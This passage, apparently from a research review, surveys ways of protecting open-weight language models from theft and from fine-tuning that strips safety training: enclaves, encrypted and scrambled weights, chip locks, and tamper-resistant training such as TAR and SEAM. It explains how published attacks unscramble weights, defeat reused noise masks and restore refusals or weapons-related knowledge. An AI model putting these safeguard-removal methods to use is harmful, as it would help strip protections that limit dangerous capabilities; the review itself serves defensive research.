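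Users might also want to load a LoRA correction that someone else had made. The enclave would then receive two thin matrices, with no training examples to inspect, and could do little except apply the correction and test the result. The hardware would ensure that the test ran as the model's maker intended, which the maker can't ensure with ordinary open weights, but a poor test could still miss harmful changes.

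### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for trusted hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With a suitable scheme, a user can combine the encrypted forms of 12 and 30 to get an encrypted 42, and never learn any of the three numbers. In general,

$$\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(a) \star \text{Enc}(b)) = a + b$$

where $\star$ is the operation that the user performs on the encrypted values. A scheme that also supports multiplication can carry out most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

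Casper and colleagues describe how a maker might release encrypted weights. Only the maker could encrypt prompts for them, which it would do through an online service. The answer would also be encrypted, so the user would need the maker to decrypt it. An interposer would reveal nothing useful, because the user's computer would never contain readable weights.

But the method is far too slow for a large language model. Chrapek and colleagues report that it can slow calculations by up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a one-second answer would take almost three hours. They also point out that it hides the weights but does not ensure that nobody has altered the calculation. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is 56,000 times as many as a model with 50 million.

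### Whether a locked model is open

Casper and colleagues do not count releases that rely on special hardware or homomorphic encryption as open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. They suggest such releases could serve as an intermediate stage, letting the maker watch how people use a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. But they expect hardware locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications, partly because smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised machines.

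The hospital would lose least from a locked release. It could keep its data in-house and use the attestation report to confirm that the program was the one it had agreed to run, although it would have to inspect the program's code to know that the program did not send data elsewhere. Researchers who study a model's internals would lose access to the numbers they need, and the hobbyist could make only the changes the maker's program allowed. Wang and colleagues designed their system to protect companies' proprietary models from theft. Users would gain from a locked release if the company would otherwise have kept its model on its own servers, but lose if it would otherwise have published readable weights.

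## Scrambled weights that need a secure key holder or a particular chip

Encrypting a whole model limits its use to people who own hardware that can protect all of it. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a model in an ordinary processor's enclave, without a graphics card, can make it up to 50 times slower.

Several research groups have therefore tried to keep only a small secret in the enclave. The rest of the weights sit in ordinary memory, where the computer's owner can read them, but they are scrambled and give poor results without the secret. Another group ties models to the quirks of particular chips instead of using an enclave. Nearly all of this work aims to stop people from stealing a company's model, but someone who wants to fine-tune away the model's refusals also needs usable weights.

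### Ruining a model with 275 changes

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an early design, showed that the secret could be small. One test used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights that sorted small pictures into ten categories with 93 percent accuracy. Changing 275 of the weights cut its accuracy to 10 percent, the same as guessing. An enclave stores the data it needs to correct the resulting errors while the model runs, so authorised users still get 93 percent accuracy.

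When the researchers altered the same number of weights at random, accuracy fell only to about 91 percent, so they trained a second network to find the most influential parts of the classifier. Within those parts, they changed only weights very close to one constant value, so the enclave could store that value once, along with a list of positions. They also kept the altered weights within the normal range, which makes them hard to pick out by size.

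Attackers could repair some of the damage. Fine-tuning another scrambled classifier on a tenth of the original training data raised its accuracy from 11 to 49 percent, compared with 92 percent before scrambling. Zhou and colleagues considered this good resistance because they assumed attackers would have little training data. That assumption is weaker for language models, because suitable text is easy to find. Scrambling also left more than 99.99 percent of ResNet-18's weights unchanged.

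### Scrambling a language model

Most of the computing time in running a language model goes to multiplying large matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. In a method called partial shielding, an unprotected graphics processor does these multiplications and the enclave performs the small steps between them. Someone with a gaming graphics card could then run the model at a reasonable speed. But the graphics processor has to hold the weights, so the maker must disguise them first.

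A common disguise multiplies each column of a weight matrix $W$ by a secret number and then shuffles the columns. If $D$ contains the secret multipliers, $\Pi$ is the shuffle and $X$ is the input, the graphics processor receives $\widetilde{W}$ and computes $\widetilde{Y}$:

$$\widetilde{W} = W D\,\Pi, \qquad \widetilde{Y} = X\widetilde{W}$$

The enclave knows $D$ and $\Pi$, so it can undo both steps:

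$$\widetilde{Y}\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} = XW$$

Suppose the correct results are 4, 10 and 6, and the secret multipliers are 2, 0.5 and 3. Scaling the columns changes the results to 8, 5 and 18, and shuffling might put them in the order 18, 8, 5. The enclave restores the order and divides by the multipliers to get 4, 10 and 6.

This correction takes little computation. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a size found in the small language model BERT-Base, the graphics processor does 589,824 multiplications for each word or word fragment, while the enclave does 768 divisions.

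### Why the scrambled weights gave themselves away

*Game of Arrows*, an August 2025 USENIX Security paper by Wang, Dong and colleagues, tested five schemes that relied mainly on scaling and shuffling, and all five failed. The schemes were SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. The researchers fine-tuned four public models (BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 and the image model ViT-Base) on three image datasets and four text datasets. They then scrambled the weights and tried to rebuild the fine-tuned models.

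Their attacker controlled everything on the device outside the enclave, had the public base model, and could collect answers from the protected model amounting to less than 1 percent of the size of its training data. With these, the attacker recovered the original positions of more than 99 percent of the columns, and their lengths with over 98 percent accuracy. On average, the rebuilt models were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from the answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when there was no scrambling.

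The largest model, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights. In a test of recognising sentiment in text, the rebuilt versions scored about 95 percent, about the same as the unprotected model. A copy made from the answers alone scored 67 percent.

The scrambled weights still resembled the public base model closely enough to reveal which column was which. A column of weights is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction either, because the model has to keep most of what it learned in pretraining. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions, a typical fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its original in the base model and 0.80 from the next closest column.

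Earlier tests missed this weakness because they used a poorer attack, training a copy directly from the scrambled weights, which gives worse results than ignoring those weights. TSQP does train the model to differ from its base, but Wang and colleagues found that the difference could not be very large without harming accuracy.

### If the base model is public

Wang and colleagues mention alignment as one reason for fine-tuning a public model, but they did not test a safety-trained chat model. Their result still suggests that scrambling may not protect one. Safety training is usually a form of fine-tuning, so the chat model's weights would probably point in nearly the same directions as the base model's. An attacker who unscrambled them could remove the refusals as easily as from any other open-weight model.

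The attacker might not need the scrambled chat model. If its maker has published the base model and added refusals only afterwards, the attacker can fine-tune the base model, which lacks the refusal training they want to remove. Unscrambling the chat model would then be worthwhile mainly for the useful skills it gained after pretraining, such as following instructions well.

A maker could avoid both problems by never publishing the base version. Wang and colleagues think simple scrambling may be enough when no public version exists for comparison, such as when a company trains its model from scratch. But researchers and developers who want to build on the base model would lose access to it.

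### A repair and its failure

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair, called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It adds a multiple of one hidden arrow, $v$, to every column before shuffling. If $w_i$ is a column and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers, the scrambled column is

$$\widetilde{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

The enclave computes $Xv$ once for each input, subtracts the right multiple of it from each result and divides by $p_i$:

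$$X w_i = \frac{X\widetilde{w}_i - q_i\,Xv}{p_i}$$

This takes more work than reordering and dividing, but far less than multiplying by the whole matrix. On a computer with an Intel enclave and an older gaming card, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds to process an input, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the enclave and 4.3 seconds with unscrambled weights. Against this scheme, the original attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 60 percent, down from 87 percent against the best earlier schemes. Copies made from the model's answers alone were only slightly less accurate.

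Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounted to solving "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is very hard. A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this argument runs in the wrong direction. A security proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem.

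They also broke the scheme itself. Every column contains some of the same hidden arrow, and an attacker can detect and remove the pattern this leaves across the matrix. The attack needed only the public base model and the scrambled weights, with no answers from the protected model and no training data. In six tests, it matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns to their originals. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs.

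Adding more hidden arrows helped somewhat. When Liu and colleagues increased the number in BERT-Base from 64 to 512, agreement with the protected model fell from about 96 to 48 percent, but the attack still matched 99.98 percent of the columns. Each extra arrow also gives the enclave more to store and compute, which uses up the savings that made partial shielding attractive.

### Newer scrambling schemes

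Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, hide the weights by adding a matrix built from two thin ones, much like a LoRA correction:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + AB^{\top}$$

The enclave removes the effect by subtracting $(XA)B^{\top}$, which is quick to compute because $A$ and $B$ are thin. The paper reports that this makes a model 1.49 times slower on average, compared with 112 times when the whole model runs inside the enclave. Reusing a few thin matrices across all layers also cuts the protected memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes.

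But thin matrices can disguise only a small part of each column. A different team, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight changes in seven schemes, including NNSplitter, ArrowCloak and LoRO, are all special cases of one formula:

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ changes a few individual weights, $L$ is a product of two thin matrices, and $D$ and $\Pi$ scale and shuffle the columns as before. These operations hide the columns' directions poorly. $S$ leaves most entries unchanged, and if $L$ has rank 2 and each column has 768 entries, $L$ changes the columns along only 2 of 768 independent directions.

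Zhou and colleagues built a single attack on the general formula and used it to make accurate copies of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The attacker needed the public base model, a small amount of task data and several scrambled versions of the same weights. Systems that change their keys regularly supply those versions, so renewing the protection gave the attacker more evidence, although it often helps with ordinary software.

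The team proposed two further kinds of scrambling that mix columns and rows together. These reduced the attack's success to roughly what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. But the researchers tested them only against their original attack, not one adapted to the new defence, and they do not claim that the scrambling is secure in general.

In *SLIM*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Wang, Guan and colleagues also mix columns together. Their design lets scrambled intermediate results pass through several layers before returning to the enclave, and they report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier schemes. Zhou and colleagues did not include SLIM in the seven schemes they analysed. ArrowCloak also looked strong in its designers' tests, so SLIM's favourable results do not show whether it would survive an attack designed for it.

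### Noise that the enclave reuses

Some systems also hide the intermediate values that the enclave sends to the graphics processor. The enclave adds random noise $m$ to a value $a$, and the graphics processor multiplies the sum by $W$. The enclave then subtracts the effect of the noise:

$$(a + m)W - mW = aW$$

To do this, the enclave must know $mW$, and computing it afresh requires the same large multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the delay on real Intel hardware. With fresh noise, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce the first word of an answer. When the enclave prepared a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixed them in different proportions each time, it took 3.6 seconds. Across their tests, fresh noise was 37 to 55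 times slower.

The shortcut is insecure because every mixture is made from the same few patterns, ten in most of the tests. Someone who sees enough mixtures can work out those patterns and filter out the noise. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of the Llama model in about six minutes, and of a model with 405 billion weights in about 100 minutes. At six minutes a layer, the smaller model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original on a set of maths problems and ran 13 times faster than the shielded version.

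Unlike the attacks on scrambled columns, this one needs no public base model, so keeping that model private would not prevent it. However, the attacker must control the device and choose some of the values that enter the enclave's masking step. The researchers ran the attacks on simulations of the published designs rather than on commercial products. Preparing more noise patterns lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number, and a small enclave has room for only about 56 of them with the Llama model.

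Reused patterns also undermine a tampering check in SOTER and TSQP. The enclave mixes test inputs, whose answers it already knows, with the real ones to catch a graphics processor returning false results. Saini and colleagues could tell the two apart, so an attacker could return correct results for the tests and alter the rest. For safety training this may matter more than theft, because altered intermediate values can also suppress refusals.

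### Locking a model to a chip

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried to protect models without an enclave or special cryptographic hardware. They divided their methods into soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on unapproved chips, and hard locks, which make it useless on them.

Soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. Some chips speed up models in which many weights are zero, for example, and of ten AI chips the researchers compared, only two supported 4-bit whole numbers. The maker fine-tunes the model to work well in a form that suits the approved chip and badly in a form that suits others. If $L_1$ is the model's error in the approved form and $L_2$ its error in the other, the training minimises

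$$L_1 + \lambda(\epsilon - L_2)^2$$

The first term keeps the approved form accurate. The second pushes the other form's error towards a high value $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. One locked image classifier kept its 93 percent accuracy in the approved form but lost 83 percentage points when a quarter of its weights were set to zero.

An unapproved chip can imitate the approved one in software, though this roughly halved the speed in a test with a language model of 2.7 billion weights. Retraining removed most of the effect of some locks after about five passes through the training data, but other locked models never fully recovered. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy. The method also failed for two different 8-bit number formats, where it damaged the approved version almost as badly as the unapproved one.

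A hard lock stores the weights in encrypted or shuffled form and derives the key from a device fingerprint, a measurable trait of the chip. Clifford and colleagues tried counting the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to do a long series of additions. This count identifies a family of chips rather than a single device, and it was the same for the Nvidia RTX 3090 and RTX A6000. Another fingerprint comes from tiny rounding errors, which vary with the chip model and software version.

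The strongest fingerprint uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a trait that arises from random manufacturing variations and that nobody can reproduce in another chip. For instance, when some Nvidia processors switch on, their memory cells settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern characteristic of each chip. The pattern varies slightly each time, so the device must correct errors to get the same key.

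The strength of a hard lock depends on how many fingerprints an attacker has to try. A fingerprint of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so if each attempt takes $t$ seconds, trying them all takes $t \times 2^b$ seconds. The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. On a small test model with ordinary encryption, each attempt took 0.3 seconds, so trying every fingerprint would take less than four days of processor time.

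The researchers slowed down key guessing by making wrongly decrypted weights look like genuine ones, so that an attacker has to run the model to check each guess. Each guess then took 1.3 seconds, for a total of about 16 days, and the slowdown should be greater for larger models. A PUF can supply a key of more than 256 bits, which has far too many possible values to try.

Clifford and colleagues summarise the costs as follows, for an attacker who has the locked model but not an approved device:

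| Lock | Tied to | Effect on other hardware | Cost of breaking it | Burden on approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Share of weights set to zero | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
| Soft | Number format | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to fine-tuning | Small |
| Hard | Clock count | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Hard | Rounding errors | No useful accuracy | High | Moderate |
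| Hard | PUF | No useful accuracy | Infeasible | Small |

They say that none of these locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with suitable access could get around them with enough effort. They intend the locks to supplement other protections, for instance to help keep a diagnostic model on an approved hospital scanner. A new driver or an ageing chip could also change a fingerprint and lock out an honest user.

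The main problem for a public release is that the locks are not designed to stop someone with physical access to an approved device, which every legitimate user would have. A hard-locked model restores its weights in memory when it loads, so an owner could copy them and publish them for use on any computer. A soft lock leaves the weights readable from the start. Neither lock prevents the owner of an approved chip from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

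### Keeping some layers on the maker's server

A maker could instead publish most of a model's layers and keep the others on its own server. The user's computer would run the published layers, send the intermediate results to the server and wait for the server's part of the calculation. Software companies already protect valuable code this way. The attacker cannot connect anything to the server's memory, and the maker can switch the server off or limit how often people use it. Like a locked release, this split could serve as the trial stage that Casper and colleagues suggest.

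Generating each new word requires contact with the server, so nobody could run the complete model offline. A hospital would also have to send out values computed from its patients' data.

An attacker might also learn too much from the published layers. Li and colleagues studied this problem in enclaves, reviewing designs from 2018 to 2023 that hid only part of a network, such as its first layers, its last layers or its largest weights. They tested one design from each of five categories against an attacker who had a public base model. The attacker's copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. With the whole model exposed, they were 4.57 times as accurate, so hiding part of the network achieved very little. A server that withheld the same layers would leave the attacker with the same published weights.

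The TEESlice paper attributes the weakness of these designs to the order of work. The company fine-tunes the whole model before deciding what to hide, and by then the valuable changes have spread throughout the network. TEESlice starts with an unchanged public model, trains small private additions to it and hides only those. In the paper's tests, this protected the private part as well as putting the whole model in an enclave did, with about a tenth of the computation.

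That solution suits a company guarding a trade secret, but it would not protect safety training. The refusals would be in the hidden additions, so the exposed part would still be a working model without them. To keep a dangerous ability from an attacker, the maker would have to hide that ability, but TEESlice hides only what fine-tuning adds and leaves what the model learned in pretraining exposed.

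## Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers accept that attackers will have a model's weights, so they try to find weights on which harmful fine-tuning fails. Honest users could then run and fine-tune the model like any other open-weight model, on any hardware and without contacting its maker. Makers who encrypt or scramble a model instead try to keep usable weights away from attackers.

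### Responding to tampering without a detector

Tamper response in software and hardware depends on something that runs during the attack. A software guard crashes the program when it detects changed code, and the IBM 4758 erases its keys when it detects a cut wire. A file of weights runs no code, so it can't respond this way. But the attacker has to run a training program, which computes gradients from the weights and uses them to update the weights, so a developer who can influence those gradients can influence the model that the attack produces.

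In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed protecting language models through what they called task blocking. The model should stay useful for its intended tasks, but adapting it to a harmful one should require so many training examples or so much computing time that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They pointed out that Meta's Llama had leaked online despite restrictions on who could download it. They argued that developers should therefore assume a model's weights will eventually become public, and build a last layer of defence into the weights themselves.

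In a small experiment, the researchers trained a BERT-style language model that could still learn to identify people's professions but would be hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the model to resist it. This largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender and did not harm its performance at identifying professions. Simpler methods that did not simulate the attack made it only slightly harder.

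A self-destructing model gives weaker protection than a self-erasing card. The card's erased keys can't be recovered, but an attacker whose model collapses during training can reload the original file and try again. The model also reacts only to training that resembles the attacks its developer simulated, whereas a checksum guard reacts to almost any change in the code it covers, however the attacker makes it.

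### How TAR rehearses an attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a modern chat model, Llama 3 8B, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed that the attacker has all the weights but only enough compute for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with a large share of the compute needed for pretraining could build a model without safeguards instead.

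"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" uses TAR mainly to keep knowledge relevant to weapons out of reach, and also to make refusals more durable. It measures that knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are not dangerous themselves, but they test expert knowledge needed for dangerous work. Random guessing gets 25 percent right.

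The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to be durable. For weapons knowledge, this meant training the model so that text on the dangerous subject produced random intermediate values. The developer then repeats the following steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the current weights, $\theta$.
2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
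3. At several points during this simulated attack, measure how well the safeguard is holding and compute the gradient that would make it hold better.
4. Compute a second gradient that preserves the original model's ordinary abilities.
5. Discard the copy and use both gradients to adjust $\theta$. This is one step of the outer loop.

For weapons knowledge, the outer loop ran 750 times. The whole process looks for weights that minimise

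$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the copy after simulated fine-tuning, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different simulated attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has defeated the safeguard, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model has lost useful abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses.

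Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the model after 64 further steps of training would take far too much computing. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original. Suppose a model has one weight, equal to 2, and the simulated attack moves it to 1.5. At 1.5, the gradient for the safeguard is −0.4, and at 2, the gradient for ordinary abilities is 0.6. If $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ is 4, $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is

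$$2 - 0.1\,(4 \times (-0.4) + 0.6) = 2.1$$

The next simulated attack starts from 2.1.

The term that preserves ordinary abilities has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

The first part is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of harmless text, $x$. The second measures how far the model's intermediate values, $h_\theta(x)$, have moved from what they were before the rehearsals began, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$.

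The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but stayed low later, so the attacker soon recovered. They instead rewarded high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next words. Entropy is about 1.39 when four words are equally likely, but about 0.17 when one has a 97 percent chance and the others 1 percent each. If entropy stays high throughout the attack, the model is not learning the harmful material. For refusals, they used a different loss, which rewarded the attacked copy for still favoring a refusal over a harmful answer.

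### What TAR achieved in its designers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the protected models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. Results after tampering are averages over the attacks. The general knowledge test excludes topics related to the blocked subject.

| Blocked subject | No protection | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
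|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Earlier methods lost almost all their effect after the attacks, while TAR kept scores much closer to random guessing. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, which would affect every honest user even if no one attacked the model.

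The averages also don't show that some attacks clearly succeeded. Six of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised accuracy back above 50 percent, and one raised it to 68 percent, almost the level of the unprotected model. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

TAR's success depended on which attacks it was trained against. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one type of attack out of training, attacks of that type restored the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 58.7 percent, compared with 29.7 percent when they included it. They see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, but a patch does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

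TAR had a modest effect on refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64 percent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised one protected model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform poorly in general if an honest user's training data happens to include material on the blocked subject.

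### Making harmful training destroy the model

Collapse, a side effect in TAR, is the purpose of SEAM, a method Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025). They argued that earlier defences only lengthened the attack, because the gradients still led towards a harmful model. SEAM is designed so that following those gradients also damages the model's general abilities.

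Let $g_a$ be the gradient computed from harmful examples and $g_b$ the one computed from harmless examples. SEAM measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Training pushes it down towards −1. When an attacker then takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on harmless ones changes by roughly

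$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

Suppose a model has two weights, $g_a$ is (0.5, −0.2), and $g_b$ is the opposite, (−0.5, 0.2). If $\eta$ is 0.1, the attacker's step lowers the harmful error by about 0.029 and raises the harmless error by the same amount. Over many steps, the model gets better at imitating the harmful examples and worse at harmless tasks.

A short attack might end before it damages the model enough, so SEAM also starts the model further from harmful answers to force the attacker to take more steps. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that without this term, the protected model was little better than guessing even before an attack. Without the $L_{\text{sd}}$ term, attacks barely affected the model's general abilities.

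SEAM was tested mainly on Llama 2 7B. Protection lowered the model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as classifying news stories about as well as before. When the protected model was fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples, gentle attacks left it mostly harmless, and the most intense one cut its general score to below 30 percent, close to guessing on some of the tests. The results were similar when the attack used categories of harmful material that were not used in SEAM's training.

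In another test, Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into harmless training data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the unprotected model's harmfulness score rose from 5 to 76.6 percent, while the protected model's rose from 3.8 to 9.5 percent. The protected model kept its general abilities, so it could still be useful to someone who accidentally trained it on some harmful data.

They considered an attack successful if it raised harmfulness above 10 percent and left the general score above 30 percent. None of the attacks in their main tests succeeded, but in the test with unrehearsed categories the gentlest attack succeeded, raising harmfulness to 11.7 percent and leaving the general score at 49.7 percent. They did not test very large models, and they left for future work attacks designed to learn a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. They report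 that a collapsed model is extremely hard to repair, though an attacker could reload the original.

### Small changes to the test

Defences like these need independent testing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that harmful questions and answers produce intermediate values resembling random noise. Its designers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

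Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests of RepNoise with the same released model, code, data and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled at random in each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates (training step sizes) they tried, the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had originally failed or only partly worked. In its best of five runs, each attack raised biosecurity accuracy above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed or fail depending on the starting conditions.

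Such variation favours the attacker, who can keep the best result. If an attack works 30 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated the discrepancy and found a fault in widely used training software, which had overridden their randomization settings. As a result, the original tests presented examples in orders already used in the simulated attacks that trained TAR. They confirmed that TAR's resistance varied in attacks of 1,000 steps, the length Qi and colleagues used, but say it was consistent in nearly all attacks of up to 500 steps. An early version of their paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

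Qi and colleagues also found that the first released TAR model still had the knowledge it was supposed to lose. It scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but over 45 percent when they asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to dangerous material accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. Cleaning the data and retraining the model removed the weakness, but Qi and colleagues found the new version overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

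Even the corrected model seemed to contain the blocked knowledge. It regained much of its biosecurity accuracy after fine-tuning only on material that TAR had tried to preserve, which should not have taught it the blocked subject. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of training unstable. If so, TAR mainly disrupts the start of an attack rather than erasing knowledge, and small differences in how someone trains the model can determine whether the safeguard works.

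### A common test for many defences

The tests of TAR, SEAM and RepNoise used different attacks and different measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Eight involved fine-tuning, including two that used harmless data to represent accidental damage. The ninth altered the model's intermediate values. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with added defences, including TAR.

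The main measure of harm was StrongREJECT, in which an automated judge scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was, so refusals and vague answers both score low. A high score does not establish that the answer would work in practice.

Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They reported the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of ability. A model that started at 45 percent, for example, had to score at least 40.5 percent. For most of this work they measured ability only with MMLU-Pro, but models that lost at least 10 percent on it usually lost at least as much on tests of conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

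With that limit in place, the most harmful attack on each model produced an average StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The highest scores for unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. More limited experiments suggested that larger models were no safer. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples.

TAR reduced Llama 3 8B's worst score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. About 8 points of this loss came from failing to answer in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on how much ability an attacked model could lose was measured from this lower score, so an attack could count as successful even if it left the TAR model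 scoring around 16 percent on MMLU-Pro. Harmful answers from such a model might be of little practical use.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, using each one's recommended settings. No defence resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced one model's average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, yet harmfulness after attacks was at least 0.70.

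To test whether the defences had done badly because their settings did not suit these models, the researchers tuned two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. In the best case, tuning Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. With TAR, the score for one Llama model fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of ability. But the same tuned models scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack, so better settings helped only against the weak one.

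### Whether collapse should count as success

A separate benchmark reached an even less favourable verdict on TAR. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested 11 models every 100 steps during an attack of 500 steps, instead of only before and after it. At each step $t$, they multiplied safety $S(t)$, the share of biosecurity questions that the model got wrong, by capability $C(t)$, its average accuracy on three general tests. They then added up the results over the whole attack:

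$$\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

This gives a model that resists for 400 steps before failing more credit than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state. A model gets a high score only if it is both safe and capable. TAR came last because its capability was only 0.144, despite an average safety of 0.917. Guessing on four-option questions would score higher than that, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format, as Hossain and colleagues had also observed.

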